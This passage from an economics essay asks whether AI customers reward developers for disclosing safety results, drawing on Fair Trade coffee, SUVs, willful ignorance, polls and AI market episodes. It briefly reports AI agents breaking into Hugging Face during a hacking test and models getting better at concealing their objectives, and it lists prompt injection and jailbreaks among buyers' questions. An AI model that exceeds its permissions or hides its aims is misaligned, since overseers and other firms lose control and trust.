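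That is hard to take literally. Few shoppers are likely to have known the 20-cent figure, and the label also stood for decent working conditions, long-term contracts and credit before the harvest. Twenty cents is worth more to a poor farmer than to someone who buys coffee at $12 a pound. Some shoppers presumably paid for the warm glow of helping, in which case the size of the benefit hardly mattered to them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with an α close to zero.

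In the other experiment, some stores raised both prices by $1 and put up a label that linked the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast held steady. The estimate is imprecise, and sales may have fallen by about 13 percent, but an ordinary $1 increase would have cut them by about a third. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by more than 30 percent, roughly as they would have without the label. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only coffee still priced at $10.99.

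The blend buyers' refusal to pay the dollar shows only that their α was below 5. A dollar is five times the farmers' premium, so even a person who minded a farmer's loss exactly as much as their own would have refused. The results therefore don't show that buyers of the French roast cared about farmers and buyers of the blend didn't.

These experiments measured what people actually bought (revealed preference). Surveys of what people say they would choose (stated preference) had suggested much more generosity. Hainmueller and colleagues cited a 2006 survey in which over 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. Yet in 2011 Americans spent an average of less than $5 per person on all Fair Trade goods.

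Sellers may not need to charge a premium. According to Hainmueller and colleagues, large American retailers typically charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for comparable coffee, presumably because certification cost so little that they could absorb it. A cheap label that increases sales by 10 percent may well pay for itself. A large AI developer might be in a similar position, because it can spread the cost of a safety report over millions of customers.

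### Safety at other people's expense

Choosing Fair Trade coffee costs a shopper only money, but car buyers face a harder choice because a heavy vehicle protects the people inside it and endangers everyone else. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest *The Effect of Heavy Vehicles on Traffic Safety* (2003), American sales of heavier vehicles, mostly light trucks, sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and vans, rose from about 2 million in 1980 to 7 million in 1998. Families bought large vehicles partly because they expected better protection in a crash.

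White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated how much this protection harmed other people. For every million light trucks that replaced cars, 34 to 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died each year. White valued these lives at $242 to $652 a year for each truck. For each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others.

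For a buyer who knows these figures, chooses the truck only for safety, and pays nothing extra for it, the benefit is one fatal crash avoided and the harm to others is 4.3 fatal crashes. The truck is worth buying only if 4.3α is less than 1, so the buyer's α must be below about 0.23. It must be lower still if the truck costs more to buy and run than a car, but it could be higher if the buyer also wants a truck to tow a boat.

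In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) analyzed more than ten million accident reports from eight American states, covering 1989 to 2008. The reports often included vehicle identification numbers, which gave the weight of each vehicle. When the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the chance of a death in the vehicle it hit rose by 40 to 50 percent. They found no sign that rural roads or aggressive drivers explained this.

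They also found that a heavy vehicle adds about as much danger for others as it adds safety for its own occupants. On that estimate, anyone with an α below 1 could still buy a heavy vehicle for its safety. White's ratio is probably higher because she compared trucks with cars and counted pedestrians and cyclists, whereas they isolated the effect of weight.

Neither study measured what buyers knew or cared about, so truck sales are weaker evidence of indifference than they appear. Many buyers have probably never thought about the car they might hit. Those who have may not find the harm large enough to change what they buy. Anderson and Auffhammer estimated that a fuel tax to cover the danger would cost the owner of a mid-size SUV about $200 a year more than the owner of a mid-size sedan. A buyer with an α of 0.2 would treat this as a difference of $40 a year, which is unlikely to change which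 car they choose.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys asking a total of 1,928 Americans about self-driving cars that must either kill several pedestrians or sacrifice their own passengers. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

In one survey, respondents imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale that ran to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice both of them to save ten or twenty pedestrians. Someone who buys the protective car to avoid that sacrifice values the two passengers' lives more than the lives of the ten or twenty pedestrians. This implies that α, the weight they give a stranger's life relative to a passenger's,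 is at most 0.2 with ten pedestrians or 0.1 with twenty.

In one survey, respondents divided 100 points among types of car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as one to buy. The answers are hypothetical, and hardly anyone will ever face such a crash, but they suggest that people's approval of a safeguard is a poor guide to whether they will buy it.

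Bonnefon and colleagues also asked about a law that would require cars to minimise deaths. On average, respondents opposed it, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with the law and 59 without it. Fear of being the only one to make the sacrifice therefore does not fully explain their reluctance.

### Buyers who would rather not know

In all these calculations, buyers know about the harm or at least think about it, but many shoppers avoid doing so. Ehrich and Irwin (2005) showed that shoppers often don't ask for ethical information about a product, even when they would use that information if they had it. Reczek, Irwin and Zane explained in *Good Intentions* (2022) that the people who care most about an issue are especially likely to avoid the information, because they find it hardest to cope with bad news.

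Ehrich's dissertation, *Willful ignorance*, reports three studies of this kind. Ehrich recorded whether people asked for information about an ethical feature of a product. She then measured how much that feature affected their choices in a conjoint task, in which people choose among products that differ in several ways. People used the information more than their requests for it would suggest. They seemed to avoid it mainly because they didn't want to feel bad, especially angry.

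Reczek and colleagues described a later experiment in which 147 students choosing between brands of jeans could look at only two of four facts about them. When one of the four was whether the company used child labour, most chose not to look at it. Those who had ignored it then rated a shopper who did look as boring, unfashionable and unsexy.

In the other experiment, 236 students memorised which brands of desk used wood from endangered rainforests and which used wood from sustainable tree farms. Fifteen minutes later, they remembered 60 percent of the sustainable desks correctly but 45 percent of the rainforest desks. An AI customer who reads an alarming safety report may remember it as less alarming when the contract comes up for renewal months later.

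Economists study the same behaviour with a simple game, reviewed in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). (This is Zachary Grossman, not the Grossman of the apple box.) A player chooses between getting $6 and getting $5. The choice also determines whether a stranger gets $1 or $5, but the player can see which option is better for the stranger only by clicking a button, which is free. If the player clicks and learns that the $5 option is better for the stranger, they can give up $1 to get the stranger $4 more, which is worth doing for anyone with an α above 0.25.

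Across 14 studies of this game, 45 percent of players (1,492 of 3,332) never clicked. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. When people could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

Grossman and Hua noted that inattention, rather than a search for excuses, may explain a sizable portion of this ignorance. The share of people who stayed ignorant varied from 16 to 73 percent between studies, and small changes in wording or layout could shift it a great deal. It was far lower when the game showed people the consequences by default. Shoppers who see a label on the shelf are in roughly that position, but most AI customers would have to look for a system card.

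When shoppers avoid thinking about a harm, the penalty for silence can weaken much more than when they care little about it. Low concern reduces what a seller loses by staying silent and what it loses by admitting harm in the same proportion. Avoidance removes only the loss from silence. A shopper who prefers not to think about child labour will happily buy jeans from a company that never mentions it, but may well stop buying from one that admits to a little.

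The worked example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a share *s* of buyers don't think about harm to strangers unless a seller brings it up. They pay a silent seller the full $120, as if its assistant were harmless. If a seller publishes its results, they see them and subtract α*e* like everyone else. Each seller still charges each buyer the most that buyer will pay. A seller at the threshold then loses as much by disclosing as by staying silent:

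α*e\** + *c* = (1 − *s*) × α × (*e\** + 100)/2

which gives

*e\** = [100(1 − *s*) − 2*c*/α] / (1 + *s*).

When *s* is zero, this is the earlier formula. The table compares a case where 40 percent of buyers avoid the subject with one where all buyers care 40 percent less. Disclosure still costs $5.

| Concern weight α | Sellers that disclose if nobody avoids the subject | If every buyer cares 40% less | If 40% of buyers avoid the subject |
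|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 83% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 17% | 7% |

However large buyers' concern (α) becomes, no more than 43 percent of sellers disclose when 40 percent of buyers avoid the subject, because concern also increases what sellers lose by admitting harm. A campaign that made AI customers more worried about biological weapons could reduce disclosure if it made more of them avoid the subject. Vu, in *Combatting willful ignorance*, warned that moralistic messages threaten people's self-image and so encourage them to avoid information, although she added that researchers should test the idea more systematically.

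The calculation assumes that published results reach people who didn't want to see them. A label on a bin of coffee does reach them, and a newspaper story about a dangerous model might, but a long technical report on a developer's website probably doesn't. If buyers who avoid the subject never see the results, they pay every seller the same. When 40 percent of buyers avoid it, the effect is the same as if everyone cared 40 percent less.

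That holds only if the buyers who avoid the information are typical, and Ehrich and Irwin's finding suggests avoiders care more than most. Suppose 40 percent of buyers have an α of 1 and the rest have an α of one-sixth, for an average of 0.5. If everyone paid attention, 80 percent of sellers would disclose. If the 40 percent who care most never look, the others' concern averages only 0.1 across all buyers, and no seller discloses.

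Avoidance may also be harder to correct than a mistake. Repeated feedback can teach buyers who misread silence, like the trusting receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game, that it is a bad sign, but it does little to change buyers who are trying not to know.

### From coffee and trucks to catastrophic risk

Many people will pay a small sum to feel that they have behaved well. If that sum doesn't grow in proportion to the harm, α shrinks as the harm gets larger, which may help explain why α is 1.5 for coffee but below 0.23 for trucks. In the coffee case, 30 cents is a lot compared with a 20-cent benefit to a farmer. Suppose AI customers would likewise pay 2.5 percent more for a model with good safety results, which is $6 a year on a $240 subscription. Dividing that by the $80 of expected harm in the earlier pandemic example gives an α of only 0.075.

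Six dollars might still be enough to cover the cost of disclosure, since a report would cost a developer with 50 million customers only 10 cents per customer. When the harm is large, customers' payments can cover that cost even if α is very low. The coffee experiment therefore offers some hope that modest concern for others could support disclosure about catastrophic risk, provided that people respond to AI safety results as they do to a Fair Trade label.

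There are good reasons to doubt that AI customers will reward disclosure. The label was simple and backed by an independent organisation. Shoppers saw it as they chose what to buy, and their purchase would help poor farmers, who were certain to receive something. An AI customer would have to find a technical report, judge the quality of its tests, and compare it with other developers' reports. Even then, the harm might never happen.

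The chance that a truck buyer will kill someone is also small, but it can be estimated from millions of crashes, and each death involves a particular vehicle. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If one occurred, nobody could trace an individual subscriber's contribution among those of the attacker, the developer, its investors and millions of other customers. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that markets partly undo one person's restraint, and their argument applies to this kind of harm, which has many small causes. In the laboratory markets, by contrast, a purchase directly affected an outsider.

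Grossman and Hua reported that people avoid information more when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, because ignorance then feels less wrong. Disagreement among experts probably has a similar effect, since a subscriber who would rather not think about engineered pandemics can find a respected scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

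## What AI customers say and what they do

When pollsters ask, most Americans say that AI worries them. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

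Small changes in wording can shift answers like these substantially. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five recent surveys that recruited respondents at random and asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited people was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In another poll, conducted by Quinnipiac University in September 2026, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

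People can give all these answers without caring about strangers at all. Someone with an α of zero who fears dying in an AI catastrophe has a good reason to want a law that makes every developer careful. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* suggests how strong that reason could be. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so the paper valued avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. But as in the earlier pandemic example, the same person has almost no selfish reason to pay extra for a careful developer's product.

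Worry hasn't kept people away from the products either. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a separate survey that roughly one in four American adults use AI chatbots every day, and overall use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024. Majorities in that survey also thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, described a similar pattern between countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which the polling company Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West." Perhaps worried people feel they need an assistant for work. They could still prefer a careful developer to a careless one, but a poll about AI in general can't measure that preference.

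### What people would pay for

A choice experiment comes closer to measuring what customers do, because people have to give up one thing to get another. In June 2026 Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Each person chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could choose neither. The plans varied in price and in whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the provider trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

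Zou varied price and features independently, so the effect of each feature can be converted into dollars. Raising the monthly price by $1 made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. A promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, so the promise was worth about as much as an $11.20 price cut. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

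All three features protect the user, so the experiment can't be used to estimate α, but its results are useful for comparison. Customers valued the least popular feature at $2.97 a month, or about $36 a year. They would pay that much to avoid the $80 of expected harm to strangers in the pandemic example only if α were about 0.45. The coffee experiment suggested a much smaller premium, about 50 cents a month.

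The dollar values are also hypothetical, and people's past behaviour suggests they are too high. More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60 percent didn't know whether their own assistant trained on what they typed. People who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing predicted their use better than a one-point rise in concern on a five-point scale. Zou concluded that the problem is a lack of information rather than indifference. But the people who know the policy may be the ones who cared enough to look it up, in which case telling everyone else would change less than the comparison implies.

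Other choice experiments on AI have measured different things. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, asked 1,989 Americans about assistants for administrative work, study, wellness, friendship and romance. Price and privacy both affected demand. Many more people chose a service when it was free, but the effect was smaller for friendship and romance. The researchers took this as a sign that people worry about how using such a service would make them look.

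Concern for one's image was one of Bénabou and Tirole's three motives for responsible behaviour, and this experiment suggests that it can influence demand for AI. Such concern may still do little for safety, because a romantic chatbot is embarrassing for its purpose, but few people notice which company's model a colleague used to write a spreadsheet formula.

The registered plan for *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, another experiment with American adults, lists price, performance, access conditions and type of provider among the features that people trade off. Safety does appear in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which people compared proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Some proposals aimed to strengthen "people's safety" and others innovation. But respondents were choosing rules for everyone, and the safety at stake included their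 own, so even a selfish person could favour the safety proposals every time.

None of these four experiments asked customers to pay to protect someone else. The other evidence about α is what customers did when a developer published late, harmed other people or took a stand on principle.

### Models released without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short initial safety report about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a safety report. If customers assumed the worst when a developer had not published a report, both products should have lost some customers or at least grown more slowly.

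Gemini's growth makes a large penalty hard to believe. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 27.7 percent of the market for AI assistants by the end of May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time, to 46.4 percent. Digital Today reported from the same estimates that Gemini had 662 million monthly users and that Grok's share was below 5 percent.

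These figures can't rule out a small penalty. Google can promote Gemini through its phones and search engine, and most people who use Gemini don't pay for it, so Gemini could have gained millions of users even if the missing report put off a few thousand. Grok's small share isn't evidence of a penalty, since nobody knows what it would have been if xAI had published on time.

Most users probably never learned that a report was missing. Many of Zou's respondents didn't know what the company that made their assistant did with their own conversations, and presumably even more didn't know whether it had published tests of the assistant's ability to help with biological weapons.

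Zou's figures on trust are consistent with this. Among people who had heard of Gemini but didn't use it, 60 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The figure for Claude was 41 percent, although its maker, Anthropic, has long presented itself as a safety-minded company. Among people who did use Claude, 76 percent ranked it in their top three. Either using Claude builds trust, or people who already trust Anthropic are more likely to try it, and Zou's survey can't show which. In both cases, Anthropic's reputation for safety doesn't seem to have reached many people who aren't its customers. Respondents may also have been thinking mainly of their own data when they judged which companies to trust.

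### The Grok images

Around January 2026, people used Grok on the social network X to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared publicly on X, so people could learn about this harm without a safety report. The victims were identifiable people, who should arouse more concern than the statistical victims of a possible pandemic.

Five months later, in Zou's survey, 20 percent of American AI users had used Grok in the past month, but fewer than 2 percent relied on it as their main assistant. Eighteen percent of Grok's users paid for it themselves, compared with 12 percent of Gemini's. Many people were still willing to use Grok, and some were willing to pay for it, but without a comparable survey from before January, it is impossible to say how many had left.

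Even a fall in use would be hard to interpret. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, which cut off customers there whether or not they objected to the images. Some people elsewhere presumably came to Grok because it would make such images. For these customers the harm to others was part of what they were buying, so *v* and *e* rose together, whereas the formula assumes they are unrelated. X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, which may have discouraged casual abuse but also made it a paid feature.

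A woman who posted photographs on X could be both a customer of the company and a victim of its product. Giving up Grok wouldn't have protected her, because strangers could still use it to alter her pictures. Cancelling similarly wouldn't protect a subscriber who fears an engineered pandemic, although the woman's danger was far more immediate.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

Customers responded much more visibly the following month. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), that label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

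Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday, 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. By Saturday Claude was top of the American download chart, ahead of ChatGPT, Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's daily estimates. Nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday. Over the first four days, removals averaged three times the previous month's level. The table shows the daily change in US downloads and daily users.

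| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | no figure |
| ChatGPT daily users | no figure | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

The effect on ChatGPT was smaller than the uninstall figures suggest. Some of Saturday's fall in daily users was probably an ordinary weekend dip, because fewer people work on Saturdays. ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier. The group QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had joined its boycott, but FOX 13 News noted in *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* that this included people who had only pledged to stop or had shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million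 weekly users.

The same movement of people was large for Claude. Its daily users in the United States rose by about 27 percent over the three days, and revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 60 percent over the first two. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as big as Claude's. If that ratio holds for the United States, Claude's three-day gain equaled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users. This looks rather like the niche in Besley and Ghatak's model, since a small developer can grow quickly by attracting the minority who care, while the market leader loses only a small share of its users.

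#### How long it lasted

Claude's growth continued well beyond the first week. Visits to its website rose from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that Claude had roughly 75 percent more paying customers than in January, based on the research firm Indagari's data on card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The card data exclude business customers and free users, as PYMNTS pointed out in *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*.

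The damage to ChatGPT is harder to find. By June it had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Its market share fell that spring, but it had already been falling. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that its share of American mobile use dropped from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026, or about two percentage points a month. That decline came before any organised boycott, so the existing trend could explain a further fall in the spring.

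#### Other reasons to switch

Claude was also growing before the refusal. New subscriptions rose fastest from late January through February, and EMARKETER, in *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, credited new products and viral marketing as well as the clash with the Pentagon. According to Lee, Claude ranked 124th in the American App Store on 28 January and was in the twenties by 22 February, so it had made most of its climb to first place before the week of the refusal. News of the standoff may have contributed to the later part of that climb.

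Some of those other attractions benefited the customers themselves. OpenAI was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT that month, and Anthropic ran commercials promising to keep them out of Claude. Zou's respondents valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, more than twice as much as keeping their conversations out of training. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing a user's saved memories from another assistant into Claude, which made leaving ChatGPT easier.

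Even people who switched because of the dispute may not have done so out of concern for strangers. Mass surveillance of Americans would include American customers, so those who oppose it are partly protecting themselves. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the contract, and some people may have downloaded Claude to express their dislike of him. Those downloads would be principled purchases of the kind Bénabou and Tirole described, but developers can't rely on this motive, because responsible conduct won't always provoke a president.

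The episode also provides little evidence of how much customers would pay. Most of Claude's new subscribers chose its $20 monthly plan, which cost the same as ChatGPT's standard plan. Someone who switched between them gave up some time and a familiar product but paid no more, so even a weak preference could have been enough. A better test of α would be how many people would still have switched if Claude had cost $22.

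#### The buyer that punished a safeguard

Some consumers rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, but a much larger customer punished it. The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, about what 830,000 people would pay for a year of Claude's $20-a-month plan. The threat to companies that did business with Anthropic was potentially more serious. *The Inference Bottleneck* put the share of Anthropic's revenue from businesses and software developers at about 80 percent, and many large businesses also sell to the government.

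The Pentagon used its bargaining power as a big buyer to demand that a developer remove limits on how its model is used. The ministry with half a million seats in the earlier example, which looked like a promising source of pressure, could do the same. A government may care a great deal about its citizens' safety and still think that unrestricted use of a model protects them better than the developer's safeguards do.

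*Pathways to AGI* read the surge of consumers as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may be better aligned than critics had assumed. That seems fair for the companies' conduct that weekend, but the surge is weaker evidence that customers reward disclosure. Anthropic had been publishing long system cards for years without a similar response, and neither company's test results were at issue in February. People learned from the news that one company had refused the Pentagon and another had made a deal with it. Like the Fair Trade label, this was easy to understand and told them which product to choose.

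### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developer's own systems, rather than criminals or careless customers, harmed another firm.

In late July and August, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends using the break-in as the middle part of a longer argument that begins with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and ends with future catastrophes. Engagious found this argument compelling to men and women of both ideologies.

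But it was an argument for safety guardrails, and Engagious didn't test whether listeners would cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The break-in was also one item among many, so listeners' support for guardrails can't be attributed to it alone. It is unclear whether OpenAI lost customers over the break-in, and ChatGPT's billion monthly users aren't evidence either way, because it reached that number in June.

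Consumers may respond less strongly than they did in February, because many ChatGPT users have probably never heard of Hugging Face and no competitor had made news that week by doing the opposite of what OpenAI did. But a company that keeps its own models on Hugging Face could be the next victim, so it has a selfish reason to ask how OpenAI contains its agents.

### What a clean test would need

In each of these episodes, several things changed at once. Developers release new models every few months, cut prices and advertise, and any of these can sway more customers than a safety report. A clean test would keep the model and the price the same and change only what customers know.

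*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, used a method that encourages honest answers about price. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as the cost of providing it could have it at cost, and nobody else could buy it. The best strategy is therefore to bid exactly what the subscription is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $6 to someone. If they bid $4 and the cost turns out to be $5, they can't buy it, even though it is worth more to them than it costs. If they bid $8 and the cost is $7, they have to pay more than it is worth to them.

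Researchers could use the same rules to measure the value of disclosure. They would offer participants real assistants, some from developers that publish their safety tests and some from developers that don't, and randomly choose which true facts to tell each participant about them.

| What participants learn | What to compare it with | What the difference in bids measures |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's published tests found little help with biological weapons | Bids for the same assistant without this information | The reward for disclosing a good result |
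| A developer has published no such tests | Bids for the same assistant without this information | The penalty for silence, once customers notice it |
| How often an assistant leaks its users' data | Bids for the same assistant without this information | The value of a user-borne risk, as a yardstick |

The experiment would have to be large. If bids for a month's subscription typically differ from the average by about $10, and customers would pay the extra 50 cents a month that the coffee experiment suggests, researchers would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. A study the size of Zou's, with different people in each group, would probably miss it.

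Participants in such an experiment would also pay more attention to safety than ordinary customers do, because the researchers would put the information in front of them. A company that resells several developers' models could run a more natural test by showing a short safety label beside each model in some weeks but not others, as the grocery stores did with Fair Trade coffee, and then counting sales and renewals. To learn how customers normally respond when a developer discloses nothing, the reseller would have to compare the developers' reports without telling anyone that some were missing.

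Researchers could more easily test whether customers reward disclosure by looking at safety reports that came out late. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and the report didn't change the model's abilities or price. If customers had been using Gemini less because the report was missing, its use should have grown more than its rivals' soon after publication. Grok 4's late report allows the same test. Daily estimates of use, such as Sensor Tower's, are detailed enough to look for such a change, though a thin or worrying report could cancel out any reward for publishing. If use didn't change, researchers would still need to ask customers whether they had known that a report was missing, since people who never noticed would behave just like people who didn't mind.

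## What business customers ask of AI suppliers

Business customers should be the most likely to draw the right conclusion when an AI supplier doesn't disclose a risk. Few consumers read system cards, but a company about to spend a million dollars on AI can pay someone to read them. Businesses also renew their contracts regularly and employ lawyers and security specialists to scrutinize suppliers.

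### The case that safety sells

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the company in 2024 as betting that safety could be a winning strategy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, explained the reasoning to a Stanford audience (McDowell, 2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk averse and don't want models that invent facts or produce harmful answers, so until recently, she said, safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment". Her brother Dario, the chief executive, sees another advantage in business customers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reported his view that companies serving consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which rewards them for making their products addictive.

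Anthropic's sales fit this account. According to Kahn, it had more than 300,000 business customers in late 2025, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in twelve months. A survey by Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI and about 20 percent for Google. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures. But data that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own investors also put Anthropic slightly ahead, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion in sales of access to models for use in other companies' software.

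The best evidence that safety contributed to these sales came from the software company Salesforce. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships team, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors.

Even customers who place no value on protecting strangers (an α of zero) might pay for some of that protection, because the same work often protects both groups. A bank, for example, wants a chatbot that nobody can trick into revealing account details. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, employs testers to attack it, and uses separate AI models to screen prompts and answers. These measures make Claude harder to trick into revealing a company's secrets or explaining how to make a bioweapon.

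The bank's demands could also lead to more disclosure. The bank wants to know how often attackers get past the safeguards so it can protect itself, but if the developer publishes that figure, everyone else learns something about the danger to them.

### Which safety customers pay for

Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's operations in the Americas, describes customers' wishes more narrowly. She told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely invent facts.

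Most of the customers in Kahn's article used Claude for reasons unrelated to other people's safety. The design company Figma chose it for one product because it wrote better code. Novo Nordisk, the drug company, used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to 15 minutes or less. Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. Figma also kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features, which a company trying to avoid dangerous suppliers presumably wouldn't do. Claude had led most public tests of coding ability until shortly before the article appeared, so its sales would probably have grown even if its safety had been average.

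Business buyers also seemed preoccupied with productivity and cost in 2026. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent). Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies as shocked by their AI bills and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. But how companies judge results isn't quite the same as how they choose a supplier. A hospital, for example, could care most about productivity and still reject every model that leaks patient records.

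A company's concern for strangers, α, is also harder to determine than a person's. The purchasing manager spends the owners' money, so α depends on what the company's managers, staff and customers will tolerate, and on what the law makes it pay. Salesforce responded to its customers' worries about security. If those customers had worried about engineered pandemics, the same pressure could have reached Anthropic, but Johnston mentioned no such worries.

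A business has selfish reasons to ask several questions about safety, and the answers differ in how much they reveal about danger to strangers.

| What a business might ask | Its own reason for asking | What the answer reveals about danger to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model invent facts? | Mistakes cost it money | Very little |
| Can hidden instructions in a document hijack the model? | Leaked data, fraudulent payments | Something about how easily criminals could attack other users |
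| Can users talk the model out of its safeguards? | Embarrassing answers under its own brand | A good deal, if the tests include weapons and hacking |
| Do AI agents exceed their permissions or hide what they do? | Damage to its own systems | A good deal about loss of control |
| How much would the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Almost none | The size of the danger |

Customers have more reason to ask about loss of control than about biological weapons. Companies now let AI agents change files and run commands, and an agent that hides what it is doing could ruin a customer's systems long before any model endangers everybody. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that models had become better at concealing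 their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they are aligned. A company that uses an agent in its payroll system would want to see those measurements.

### What goes into the contract

Before signing a contract, a large company usually sends the supplier a security questionnaire. The questions cover how the supplier encrypts data, which employees and subcontractors can see it, and how quickly it would report a breach. In questionnaires for AI suppliers, companies typically also ask whether the supplier trains its models on customers' data.

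Buyers often accept an auditor's report or a certificate in place of some of these answers. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy. A developer could get a clean report without testing whether its model helps with weapons. Good security does protect strangers in one way, because it makes the model harder to steal.

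ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, comes closer to covering third-party harm. To be certified, a company needs a process for assessing how its AI systems might affect individuals, groups and society. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't have to publish its assessments. A buyer can therefore learn from the certificate that the developer has an assessment process, but not the results.

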